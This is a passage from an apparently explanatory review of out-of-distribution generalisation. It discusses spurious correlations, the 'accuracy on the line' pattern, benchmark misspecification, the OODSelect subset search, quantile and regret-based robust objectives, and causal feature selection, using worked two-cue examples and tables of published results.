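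A model that handles sketches because it saw many of them in pretraining is still useful to a developer, for whom the pretraining data are additional training environments. But a researcher can't tell from its result whether the training method produces robustness in new environments.

The cleanest solution is to control the pretraining data. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) trains CLIP models on collections that leave out chosen visual styles. Models trained on a wide range of other styles did significantly better on the missing style than models trained on natural images alone. In some cases, models trained on only some classes in the test style did worse on the remaining classes than models trained without that style.

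## Does a high benchmark score show that a model does not rely on spurious features?

A high score in a new environment is evidence against reliance on spurious features only if such reliance would have lowered the score. In the two-cue problem, the colour-only rule, which uses the spurious feature, has an accuracy of 80% in a test environment with $p$ = 0.8, while the shape-only rule has 75%. At $p$ = 0.1 the colour-only rule scores 10%. With real images, nobody knows in advance whether relying on spurious features will raise or lower the score in a given test environment. Researchers have tried to find out by comparing the scores of many models inside and outside the training environments.

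### Accuracy on the line

*In-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on fresh data from the training environments, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is accuracy on data from other environments. Researchers train many models on the same data and plot each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that the points often lie close to a rising straight line, a pattern now known by the paper's title.

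Miller and colleagues found this correlation on variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 (a collection of labelled photographs), on satellite images, on camera-trap photographs and on an artificial task of estimating an object's pose. It held across network architectures, training settings, amounts of training data and lengths of training. It was weaker for some artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue images of Camelyon17. The researchers suggest a possible explanation based on Gaussian data, in which the strength of the correlation depends on how the shift changes the covariance of the inputs.

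The axes usually have a *probit* scale, which replaces each accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. This stretches differences near 100%, so that a rise from 95% to 97.5% covers about the same distance as a rise from 50% to 62.5%. A set of models has the correlation property if, for some number $a$ and some small $\epsilon$, every model $f$ in the set satisfies

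$$\left|\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}}(f)\big)-a\,\Phi^{-1}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{OOD}}(f)\big)\right|\le\epsilon$$

The line rises if $a$ is positive and falls if $a$ is negative. Most papers report the Pearson correlation $r$ of the transformed accuracies, which ranges from −1, when the points lie exactly on a falling line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising one.

A correlation measures how closely the points follow a line, but not where the line lies. Suppose three models have accuracies of 80%, 85% and 90% in the training environments and 50%, 55% and 60% in other environments. The correlation between the two sets of untransformed accuracies is 1, although each model loses 30 percentage points. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that real lines tend to lie off the diagonal where the two accuracies would be equal. On the camera-trap photographs, networks pretrained on ImageNet followed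 a different line from networks trained from scratch.

If the line held everywhere, a developer could choose between models by in-distribution accuracy alone. *Agreement-on-the-Line*, by Baek, Jiang and colleagues, describes this as a useful tool for model selection. Some researchers went further and concluded that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice, because a model that improved its in-distribution accuracy by relying on a spurious feature should do worse elsewhere, and the plots contained few such models. But the plots cover only the environments and models chosen for testing, and either choice could hide the harm from relying on spurious features.

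### Falling lines on real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for the missing cases. They began with a large study by Wenzel and colleagues, who had found four patterns in such plots and reported no trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Teney and colleagues added a fifth pattern, the falling line:

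| Pattern across models | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| Rising line | The shift is mild, and better in-distribution accuracy carries over |
| Vertical line | Models that do equally well in distribution rely on different features, and some of these fail elsewhere |
| Horizontal line at low accuracy | The shift is so severe that nothing the models learned carries over |
| No clear trend | As for the vertical line, but the task is hard enough to spread out in-distribution accuracy too |
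| Falling line | Features that raise in-distribution accuracy lower it elsewhere |

Their main experiment used Camelyon17. They took ten networks that the makers of the dataset had trained from different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each, once for each combination of ten new seeds and 1 to 10 passes through the data. This gave 1,000 ERM models. They then repeated the procedure with a penalty that pushed the classifiers in each group of 24 to rely on different features, which gave another 24,000 models.

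For nearly all of the ten networks, ERM models trained for different lengths of time had lower out-of-distribution accuracy when their in-distribution accuracy was higher. Their in-distribution accuracies differed only slightly, so this trend was sometimes visible only on a magnified plot. The more diverse classifiers covered a wider range of in-distribution accuracies and made the pattern obvious. As in-distribution accuracy increased, out-of-distribution accuracy first rose and then fell.

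Whether this pattern appears depends on the models plotted. When Teney and colleagues kept only the ERM models trained for ten passes and put all ten networks on one plot, the vertical line that Wenzel and colleagues had found replaced the falling lines. They make a similar objection to the Spawrious study, in which Lynch and colleagues found no correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy. Lynch and colleagues had tuned every method for in-distribution accuracy, so the models barely differed on that axis and the plot could show only a narrow range of it.

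Teney and colleagues also tested five other datasets with ordinary training methods. On four of them, out-of-distribution accuracy fell to some extent as in-distribution accuracy rose. This trade-off was clear on Waterbirds and on a dataset of scientific articles whose test data come from later years, both between methods and between stages of the same training run. Choosing the model with the best in-distribution accuracy would have missed the most robust models. These results refute the claim that trade-offs never occur on real data, but they don't show how often they occur, which Teney and colleagues say is difficult to estimate.

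In a linear model, adding a spurious feature can provably lower the in-distribution loss and raise the out-of-distribution loss. Extra noise in the feature is enough to cause this, even if its correlation with the target does not change sign. Suppose the target is $y = x + u$, where $x$ is a stable feature and $u$ is unobserved noise, each with variance 1. The spurious feature $s$ is $y$ plus noise of variance $v$, with $v = 0.25$ in training, and $x$, $u$ and this added noise are independent. Using only $x$ gives a mean squared error of 1 in every environment. The best predictor in training is $0.2x + 0.8s$, with an error of 0.2. If $v$ is 4 in the test environment, this predictor's error rises to 2.6. It does worse than using only $x$ once $v$ exceeds 1.5, even though $s$ is still positively correlated with the target.

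Strong spurious correlations also undermine methods that predict a model's accuracy in a new environment without labels. Baek and colleagues developed one such method after finding that the rate at which two models agree often follows a line too. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compares a range of these methods and finds that they fail on datasets whose subpopulations have a strong spurious correlation between attribute and class. As a check, it also divides PACS by class, creating subpopulations without such a correlation. Five of the methods then ranked models reasonably well, with average rank correlations between 0.64 and 0.79.

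### When does a test environment expose a spurious feature?

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the rising lines on popular benchmarks appear because the benchmarks lack the shifts that would reveal the harm from spurious features, not because these features do little harm. They call a benchmark *misspecified* if it does not include shifts in spurious correlations that meaningfully affect out-of-distribution accuracy. As Stanford HAI explains, a model can use every correlation in the training data of such a benchmark and still generalise well to its test data. In a *well-specified* benchmark, relying on spurious correlations lowers out-of-distribution accuracy.

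In the two-cue problem, the colour-only rule is less accurate than the shape-only rule only when $p$ is below 0.75, the accuracy of the shape-only rule. At $p$ = 0.8, colour is less reliable than in the pooled training data, but the colour-only rule is still more accurate than the shape-only rule.

An earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives a sufficient condition of this kind. A shift is a reliable test if it reverses the non-causal correlations or reduces their signal-to-noise ratio far enough. The reduction needed depends on how well the stable feature predicts the label. If shape predicted the label correctly only 55% of the time, $p$ would have to fall below 0.55 before ignoring colour improved the score.

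A benchmark score depends on the training data as much as on the test environment. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) adds a fourth environment to ColoredMNIST in one experiment. When colour was related to the label in the usual direction in the added environment, accuracy in the reversed environment stayed far below accuracy in the others. When the added environment was also reversed, the accuracies were much closer together. As in the two-cue problem, ERM relies on shape once the colour cue is reversed in enough of the pooled data, so accuracy in the reversed test environment no longer distinguishes ERM from a method designed to ignore colour.

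A model can score well even in a reversed environment while relying on a spurious feature. At $p$ = 0.1, the reversed colour rule beats the shape-only rule. Similarly, in clinical experiments with an artificial feature, Zhang and colleagues found that a model trained on data from the test region scored exceptionally well there, but it relied completely on the feature in its reversed form and would have transferred very poorly. A good score in a reversed environment is therefore little evidence that a model avoids spurious features if the model was trained on data from that environment, or if the person who tuned it had access to such data.

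#### What the audit found

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues derive conditions under which a distribution shift reliably tests whether a model relies on spurious correlations. They conclude that in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy should not have a strong positive correlation under these conditions. They find such a correlation, known as accuracy on the line, in most of the leading benchmarks. According to Stanford HAI, the audit covered datasets from DomainBed and WILDS, and many of the image datasets were misspecified. The researchers also examined a collection of online comments and concluded that spurious correlations are a concern for language models too.

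The correlations can be very strong. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations, across hundreds or thousands of models per dataset, of 0.89 for a held-out camera-trap site in Terra Incognita, 0.86 for chest X-rays from a held-out source and 0.81 for the sketches in PACS.

Misspecification would also help explain why specialised methods rarely improve on ERM. In a test environment with $p$ = 0.8, a method that removes colour scores five points lower than ERM as a result. A researcher who looked only at the score would conclude that the method had failed. If the benchmarks resemble this environment, the finding that specialised methods rarely beat ERM is weak evidence about whether they remove spurious features. The finding would still matter to a developer whose own environments resemble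 the benchmarks.

According to Stanford HAI, the paper recommends that researchers prioritise benchmarks without accuracy on the line, be wary of averaging results across datasets, and consider other ways of selecting models when an evaluation does not reflect the intended use.

### Does a rising line prove that a benchmark is unfit?

A rising line is good evidence of misspecification only if the plotted models differ in how much they rely on the spurious feature. Suppose that a model in the two-cue problem follows colour on a share $a$ of inputs and shape on a share $b$, and guesses on the rest. Its accuracy is $0.5 + a(p-0.5) + 0.25b$. Since $p$ = 0.85 in the pooled training data, the accuracies are related by

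$$A_{\text{test}} = A_{\text{train}} - a\,(0.85-p)$$

where $p$ is now the value in the test environment. The loss of accuracy is the model's reliance on colour multiplied by the fall in colour's reliability.

If every model follows colour on the same share of inputs, they all have the same drop in accuracy, and the points lie exactly on a rising line whatever the value of $p$. For example, if models follow colour on 40% of inputs and shape on anything from 10% to 60%, their training accuracies run from 66.5% to 79%. At $p$ = 0.1 each model loses 30 points, so their test accuracies run from 36.5% to 49%. The correlation between training and test accuracy is 1, even though every model does worse than a coin toss in the test environment. The size of the drop reveals the problem, but the correlation does not measure it.

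The next table compares two more varied populations of models. In one, every model follows either colour or shape on each input, so $a + b = 1$ and more of one means less of the other. In the other population, $a$ and $b$ vary independently and by the same amount. The correlations are for plain accuracies, without the probit scale:

| $p$ in the test environment | Accuracy of the colour-only rule | $r$ when models trade one cue for the other | $r$ when the shares vary independently |
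|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 80% | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.6 | 60% | −1 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 50% | −1 | 0.58 |
| 0.3 | 30% | −1 | −0.05 |
| 0.1 | 10% | −1 | −0.38 |

The shape-only rule scores 75% in every row. For models that trade one cue for the other, the line changes direction at $p$ = 0.75, where the colour-only rule starts to score lower than the shape-only rule. The correlation is then a perfect test of whether the benchmark is well specified, but it is a poor test when some models have learned more than others. At $p$ = 0.6 the shape-only rule scores 15 points higher than the colour-only rule, but the correlation is still 0.84. If the share for shape varies three times as much as the share for colour, the correlation is 0.60 even at $p$ = 0.1.

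Real collections of models often mix small and large networks, trained briefly or for a long time, and much of the variation in their accuracy probably comes from general skill. A correlation near 0.9 in such a collection is consistent with a harmless shift, but also with a harmful one that affects all the models about equally. The experiments of Teney and colleagues suggest including models trained to rely on different features. If the correlation is still positive, the case that the benchmark is misspecified is much stronger.

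A benchmark that can't test for spurious features may still be useful. Sketches in PACS test whether a classifier can handle an unfamiliar style, so a method that scores higher on them has made some improvement. *Compass and certificate*, by Koyejo, one of the researchers behind the audit, distinguishes between using a benchmark to guide progress and using it to certify that a system is ready. If models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment, that is a reason to doubt that the benchmark can certify robustness to spurious features.

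#### A broken line has other causes too

A weak or negative correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy does not show that a benchmark is well specified, either. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data combined with nuisance features can be enough to make the correlation negative. For a linear classification model, the paper proves a lower bound on out-of-distribution error that depends on the noise and on these features. A test set with random labels would also remove the correlation, because every model would score about the same on it, but it would not test anything.

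Methods can also rank differently on different benchmarks designed around spurious correlations. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compares published worst-group accuracies for many methods. Methods that did well on Waterbirds did only slightly better than average on CelebA and tended to do worse on NICO++. Average worst-group accuracy was 78.4% on Waterbirds and 37.8% on NICO++, but the standard deviations across methods were similar, at 6.2 and 5.8 points, so the rankings don't differ because one benchmark was too easy to separate the methods. A high score on one of these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence that a method will handle a different spurious feature.

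Another option is to keep the environments and change the score. *Towards a Better Evaluation of Out-of-Domain Generalization* (2024) describes a model that relies on a spurious correlation but has a higher worst accuracy over the tested environments than an invariant model, 80% compared with 75%. These are also the worst accuracies of the colour-only and shape-only rules over our two training environments. The paper proposes a "worst+gap" measure, which adds a penalty for differences between environments. If the gap is the difference between the highest and lowest error, the colour-only rule scores 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30 and the shape-only rule scores 0.25, so the shape-only rule ranks higher. But the measure only penalises variation among the tested environments, which may be too small to change the ranking. With test environments at $p$ = 0.90 and $p$ = 0.87, the colour-only rule would score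 0.13 + 0.03 = 0.16 and again rank above the shape-only rule.

### Test subsets on which better models do worse

A benchmark with a rising line may still contain many images on which spurious features do harm, hidden among others on which they help. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues search for these images with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train many varied models on the training environments and measure each model's in-distribution accuracy on held-out data.
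2. Record, for every model and every test example, whether the model classified the example correctly.
3. Fix a subset size $S$ and look for the $S$ test examples on which accuracy has the lowest correlation with in-distribution accuracy.
4. Measure the correlation on these examples again with models that took no part in the search.

Trying every subset is impossible, so the search gives each example a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. With $\mathbf{s}$ for the vector of weights, it minimises

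$$\text{corr}\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ID}},\,\text{acc}^{\mathbf{s}}_{\text{OOD}}\big)+\lambda\,\big(S-\|\mathbf{s}\|_1\big)^2$$

where the last term keeps the total weight close to $S$. The search may settle on a subset that is not the best one, so it can miss larger subsets with a negative correlation.

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues count a correlation below −0.3 as a falling line. These are the largest subsets they found that meet this threshold:

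| Dataset | Test examples | Largest subset with a falling line | Share of test examples | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
| CivilComments (online comments) | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS (objects in four photo collections) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
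| Terra Incognita | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

The chest X-ray task is to decide whether an image shows any abnormal finding, and the test images come from a source that supplied no training data. The correlation is 0.86 over all test images but −0.60 over the 55,000 selected ones. In Terra Incognita, a subset of 1,000 photographs has a correlation of −0.77. PACS shows much less of the effect, which fits the low correlation shift that other researchers measured between its styles.

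Several checks support the finding. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set. Subsets of the most often misclassified examples had correlations near zero, so OODSelect does more than collect hard examples. Choosing the test images least similar to the training images, as measured by CLIP, also failed to find the negative correlations. Rank correlations, which are less sensitive to a few unusual models, led to the same conclusions. The effect changed in strength but persisted when the search and the final measurement used models from different architecture families.

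The subsets also have some recognisable content. In Terra Incognita, the search tended to leave out bobcats in the centre of a daylight photograph and to select bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared. In the X-ray subset, 68% of images had the label "Pleural Other", compared with 61% of all test images. The share without any finding hardly changed, at 39% and 38%. Language and vision models gave inconsistent descriptions of the subsets, including "x-ray or radiographic" for VLCS, a set of ordinary photographs.

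Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models that had not been trained specifically on the datasets. Models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to be more accurate on the selected examples too, with correlations of 0.62 or more. The researchers warn against taking this as a sign of robustness, because both sets of images may have been new to the models, or both may have been in their pretraining data. In either case, the comparison would not be between training environments and other environments.

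### Could the selection create the effect?

Using separate models for the final measurement rules out the possibility that the search found a negative correlation only by chance. If models made their errors at random, some examples would happen to favour the less accurate models, and a search could collect them, but the same pattern would not recur in a different group of models. This check does not show why a pattern recurs.

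The two-cue problem shows how large such a subset can be without any change of environment. Take 1,000 fresh examples from the pooled training distribution, with $p$ = 0.85. On average the cues divide them as follows:

| Which cues are right | Examples | Effect of following colour instead of shape |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 637.5 | None |
| Colour only | 212.5 | Gain |
| Shape only | 112.5 | Loss |
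| Neither | 37.5 | None |

Among models that follow either colour or shape on each example, those that follow colour more often have higher in-distribution accuracy. If we remove the examples where only colour gives the right answer, these models do worse than those that follow shape more often. On the remaining 79% of examples, the colour-only rule scores 81% and the shape-only rule 95%. Accuracy on this subset therefore falls in a perfect straight line as in-distribution accuracy rises. New models of the same kind would fall on the same line, even though the underlying distribution has not changed.

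Shape is right on 95% of the selected examples but only 75% of all examples, because the selection removed many of its failures. The subset therefore doesn't preserve shape's usual relation to the label. A negative correlation on a selected subset shows that some models rely on a cue that fails on part of the data, but it doesn't show that a new hospital or camera site made the cue less reliable. Running the same search on fresh data from the training environments would help distinguish these two explanations.

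The size of a subset can also be misleading. Examples that every model classifies correctly do not affect the direction of the line, so a search for a large subset can include as many of them as it finds. For example, a test set with two classes might have 1,000 images, of which 600 are so easy that every model gets them right and 50 have the wrong label. On the mislabelled images, a model that recognises 90% of the true classes scores only 10%, while one that recognises 60% scores 40%. On all 650 images together, the better model scores 93.1% and the weaker one 95.4%, so the line falls, but only because of the 50 mislabelled images. No spurious feature is involved, and the result would hold for new models too.

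Label errors are probably not the main explanation for the published subsets. Mislabelled images would be among those that good models "misclassify" most often, but Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues found correlations near zero on the most misclassified examples. This check is not conclusive, because those examples also include hard images with correct labels. Better models do better on these images, which could cancel out the effect of the mislabelled ones.

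In the preprint's abstract, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues say that the positive correlation is "often" an artefact of pooling different kinds of examples. In the conference version they say only that it can be one, which fits the evidence better. MIT EECS's summary for a general audience, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, says that some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. The correlation describes how models rank on that subset as a whole, so the best in-distribution models may still classify most of those patients correctly. The figure is easy to misread as a failure on three quarters of the patients.

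The subsets are most informative when they match conditions that could make up most of the data at a real site. A camera trap may take mostly infrared photographs during long winter nights, and a clinic may see mainly patients with pleural disease. There, a subset that looked artificial within the benchmark would resemble the site's data, and the model with the best overall score could be the wrong choice. Someone who knows the site would have to judge how likely such conditions are, and new data from the site would be a better test than the selected images.

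## Is the worst case the right thing to minimise?

Worst-case risk does not depend on how likely each environment is, so a rare environment counts as much as a common one. Critics also object that one noisy environment can determine the maximum, that spurious features are useful wherever their relation to the label holds, and that large, varied training data may make the objective unnecessary.

### When the worst environment is improbable

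Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, replace the maximum with a quantile. They assume that environments are random draws from a distribution $\mathbb{Q}$, for example over the hospitals that might use a system. A classifier's risk then varies at random from one draw to the next, and quantile risk minimisation solves

$$\min_{f,\,t}\ t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_{e\sim\mathbb{Q}}\big[R_e(f)\le t\big]\ \ge\ \alpha$$

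The level $\alpha$ is the share of environments in which the classifier must keep its risk at or below $t$. Setting $\alpha=0.5$ gives the median risk, and $\alpha=1$ gives the worst case, except that environments with zero probability no longer count.

Suppose that in the two-cue problem 50% of environments have $p$ = 0.9, 45% have $p$ = 0.8 and 5% have $p$ = 0.1. At $\alpha$ = 0.95 the best classifier is the colour-only rule, whose error is at most 0.20 in 95% of environments. At any higher $\alpha$ the reversed environments, with $p$ = 0.1, are also included, and the shape-only rule is best, with an error of 0.25.

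A quantile of the risk (called "value at risk" in finance) does not depend on how large the risks above it are. The colour-only rule would score the same at $\alpha$ = 0.95 if its error in the remaining environments were 0.30 instead of 0.90. A stricter alternative, the *superquantile*, averages the risk over the worst environments. Over the worst 10%, the colour-only rule averages 0.55 and the shape-only rule 0.25.

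Nobody knows $\mathbb{Q}$ in practice, so Eastwood and colleagues estimate the distribution of risks from the training environments. Their algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth curve to the training risks and minimises the curve's $\alpha$-quantile. The curve extends beyond the largest training risk, so a high $\alpha$ also penalises differences in risk between environments. If the curve is Gaussian, its quantile is the mean risk plus a multiple of the standard deviation. For the two original training environments, the colour-only rule has a mean error of 0.15 and a standard deviation of 0.071, while the shape-only rule has 0.25 and zero. EQRM prefers the shape-only rule once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.92. Minimising the larger training risk selects the colour-only rule, so EQRM with a high $\alpha$ can be more cautious than that method.

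On ColoredMNIST, EQRM scored 71.4% in the reversed test environment after a warm-up with ERM, but only 53.4% without the warm-up. The variance version of risk extrapolation scored 71.6%, group DRO 29.0%, and ERM on greyscale images 72.1%.

Camera traps gave a better test of quantiles, because the data contain 243 training sites and 48 test sites. The numbers below are losses, so lower is better:

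| Method | Mean over sites | 90th percentile | Worst site |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| EQRM, $\alpha$ = 0.50 | 1.11 | 2.15 | 4.11 |
| EQRM, $\alpha$ = 0.90 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, $\alpha$ = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

The results only partly match the theory. EQRM with $\alpha$ = 0.75 had a loss of 5.45 at its worst site, higher than ERM's. EQRM with $\alpha$ = 0.90 also had a lower median loss than EQRM with $\alpha$ = 0.50, although the setting $\alpha$ = 0.50 was supposed to minimise the median.

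On a dataset of molecules, EQRM with $\alpha$ = 0.99 had a worst loss of 7.16, compared with 16.04 for ERM, and its mean loss was only slightly higher, at 0.053 compared with 0.051. The environments average fewer than four molecules each, so the worst loss may depend on just a few molecules. On five DomainBed datasets, EQRM averaged 64.1% accuracy, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 64.6% for CORAL, but these datasets have too few environments to measure a quantile.

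The main weakness of the approach is its assumption that training and future environments are independent draws from the same distribution. Eastwood and colleagues admit that this is rarely true, since hospitals share funders and suppliers. They suggest choosing 100 US hospitals at random, training on their data and deploying the classifier across the country. The number of hospitals matters because, if 5% have a reversed correlation, a random sample of ten has a 60% chance of missing all of them, while a sample of 100 has a 0.6% chance.

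A company that serves many similar sites, and can sample them, has a good reason to prefer minimising a quantile of the risk. The worst case is the safer criterion if an adversary can choose the conditions, or if future sites may be of a kind that nobody could sample. There is also a case for it when the same people would bear all the errors, since a guarantee that covers 95% of hospitals does not help patients at the other 5%.

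### Noisy environments and regret

Suppose that in one hospital the labels are random and unrelated to the images. Always answering 50% gives a log loss of 0.693 in every hospital, and in this one any other prediction does worse on average. So as long as this hospital is in the set, the optimally robust predictor answers 50% to everything, whatever the other hospitals' data look like.

The usual remedy is to minimise worst-case *regret*. The regret of a classifier in an environment is its risk minus the lowest risk that any classifier in the class achieves there:

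$$\text{Regret}_e(f) = R_e(f)-\min_{f'\in\mathcal{F}}R_e(f')$$

If the shape cue is right 75% of the time in all the other hospitals, and the classifier uses only that cue, it minimises worst-case regret by assigning a probability of about 63% to the label that shape indicates. Its regret is then 0.034 both in the random hospital and in the others. It is underconfident in most hospitals, but it still uses the image.

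*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives a simpler example, in which the task is to estimate a mean under squared loss. One distribution always produces 0.1, while the other produces 0 or 1 with equal chance, so its mean is 0.5. The only permitted estimates are 0.3 and 0.6. Their worst-case risks are 0.29 and 0.26 respectively, so minimising worst-case risk selects 0.6, although 0.3 is the better estimate of the two means taken together. Nearly all of the risk in the second distribution is noise that no estimate can remove. The worst-case regrets are 0.03 for 0.3 and 0.21 for 0.6, so minimising worst-case regret selects 0.3.

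#### Regret in the two-cue example

Minimising worst-case regret instead of worst-case risk can also change how a predictor uses a spurious feature. In the two-cue problem with log loss, suppose the environments are $p$ = 0.8 and $p$ = 0.1. A mixture of the two has $p$ = 0.5, so minimising worst-case risk gives colour no weight, as before. But the lowest achievable loss is 0.415 at $p$ = 0.8 and only 0.277 at $p$ = 0.1, because reversed colour is right 90% of the time there. Ignoring colour therefore causes more regret at $p$ = 0.1.

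The minimax theorem applies to regret as well, since the baselines do not depend on the classifier. The solution is again the best predictor for some mixture, here the one with $p\approx 0.4344$, which makes the two regrets equal. The weight on colour is then about −0.26, compared with 1.10 on shape:

| Criterion | Weight on colour | Loss at $p$ = 0.8 | Loss at $p$ = 0.1 | Regret at $p$ = 0.8 | Regret at $p$ = 0.1 |
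|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case risk | 0 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.147 | 0.286 |
| Worst-case regret | −0.26 | 0.628 | 0.490 | 0.213 | 0.213 |

Both predictors choose the label that shape indicates, so both are right 75% of the time. The second is about 70% confident when the cues agree and 80% confident when they disagree. With $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.1 the two baselines would be equal, and both criteria would produce predictors that ignore colour. A developer who wants a classifier that never uses colour can't rely on minimising regret to produce one.

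#### Where regret chooses badly

Agarwal and Zhang acknowledge that regret can make the worse choice. In their counterexample three classifiers have the following risks, where $\epsilon$ is a tiny positive number:

| Classifier | Risk in environment 1 | Risk in environment 2 | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| $f_3$ | $0.5+\epsilon$ | 0.4 | $0.5+\epsilon$ |

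Minimising worst-case risk selects $f_3$. Minimising worst-case regret instead selects $f_2$, whose risk is $\epsilon$ lower than that of $f_3$ in the first environment and 0.5 higher in the second. The problem is $f_1$, which is useless in the second environment but sets a baseline of zero risk in the first that neither $f_2$ nor $f_3$ can approach.

Regret also requires an estimate of each environment's baseline. According to *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024), Agarwal and Zhang's method runs ERM separately on each environment and subtracts the resulting loss inside a training loop like that of group DRO. The paper also proposes an alternative that adapts to unknown noise levels. The ERM baseline can be badly wrong when a large network is trained on a small environment. A network that memorises 56 images has a training loss near zero, however noisy the labels are, so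 subtracting that loss makes regret almost the same as risk.

Regret is the better criterion for training one classifier that must serve sites of unequal difficulty. Risk matters more for deciding whether to use the classifier at all. If a clinic's scans are so poor that the classifier gets half the diagnoses wrong, the clinic has little reason to use it, even if no other classifier would do better.

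### Giving up features that usually help

Removing a spurious feature makes predictions worse in environments where the feature would have helped. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, measured this loss on 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They sorted each task's inputs by their likely causal relation to the target. For a diabetes diagnosis, education and past smoking counted as causes, obesity as "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also affect weight, and high blood pressure as an effect. They then trained about 42,000 models on the different feature sets and tested them in other domains, such as another racial group in the diabetes task.

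Models trained on all the features had the highest accuracy inside and outside the training domain in all 16 tasks, within statistical error. In seven tasks, models restricted to clear causes did little more than predict the most common label. Adding effects of the target to the causal features improved accuracy in new domains in all five tasks where such effects were available. In the eight tasks with enough training domains, IRM, risk extrapolation and three related methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

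The comparison puts the causal models at a disadvantage because the selection often discards nearly all the features, keeping only 5 of 7,491 for hospital mortality. Nastl and Hardt therefore also tried 500 random subsets of features per task. Hardly any significantly beat the full set, and the exceptions all came from one task, predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. These subsets left out the skill that the question tests, which is almost certainly a cause of the answer.

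Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that the chosen causes were often unstable. In three of the tasks with the largest gaps between causal and full models, several supposed causes, including race and place of birth in the income task, had some of the largest changes in their relation to the target. Many non-causal features barely changed, so the full models had more stable features to use. The supposed causes may have been unstable because they were mislabelled as causal or because unmeasured causes differ between domains.

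Their simulation shows what it takes to reverse the result. The target is

$$y = ax + s\,\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r} + \text{noise}$$

where $x$ is the cause, $\mathbf{r}$ contains the other features and $s$ is 1 in training. With $s$ = 1 in the test domain, regression on all features is more accurate. With $s$ = −1, regression on $x$ alone is. If $x$ and $\mathbf{r}$ are independent with mean zero, and $V$ is the variance of $\mathbf{b}^{\top}\mathbf{r}$, the errors beyond the noise are $(s-1)^2V$ for all features and $s^2V$ for $x$ alone. The break-even point is therefore $s$ = 0.5. The relation has to lose more than half its strength before discarding $\mathbf{r}$ pays.

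The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nastl and Hardt say their results are consistent with the causal theory but contradict the idea that its assumptions hold in data like theirs. Their experiments are good evidence against choosing features by causal status, but weaker evidence about worst-case risk, because the few observed domains may not include the worst one.

Nastl and Hardt also suggest a theoretical reason for their result: if domains are positive reweightings of one another, the classifier with the lowest error in one has the lowest error in all. This is true if the weights depend only on the inputs, but if they can also depend on the label, the two-cue problem is a counterexample. Its environments with $p$ = 0.9 and $p$ = 0.1 contain the same combinations of shape, colour and label in different proportions, and the best rule in one is the reverse of the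 best in the other.

#### Adapting to the new environment

A developer may be able to leave out a spurious feature at first and use it later. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues recommend using only the stable features when the developer knows nothing about the test environment, but also give a method that uses every feature once some examples from that environment are available.

In the two-cue problem, even unlabelled examples make the two environments easy to tell apart. The cues agree with probability $0.25+0.5p$, so in 100 photographs they agree on about 65 at $p$ = 0.8 and about 30 at $p$ = 0.1, and each count has a standard error of less than 5. A classifier that measured the agreement could reverse the colour rule at $p$ = 0.1 and err 10% of the time instead of 25%.

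The calculation works only because shape is still right 75% of the time and the cues are independent given the label. If shape also became less reliable, the same count would give the wrong value of $p$. Adaptation therefore still depends on knowing a stable feature. It also needs a batch of data before the first decision, which a wildlife survey can collect more easily than an emergency ward.

#### Is one classifier for every environment too restrictive?

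Jeong, Kahng and Kim (2025), in *Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, argue that a single classifier is too restrictive when the best decision rule differs between environments. Their method, MEDRO, trains one feature extractor with a separate final layer, or "expert", for each of the $m$ environments. Let $R_{i,j}$ be the risk of expert $i$ on data from environment $j$. The training objective is

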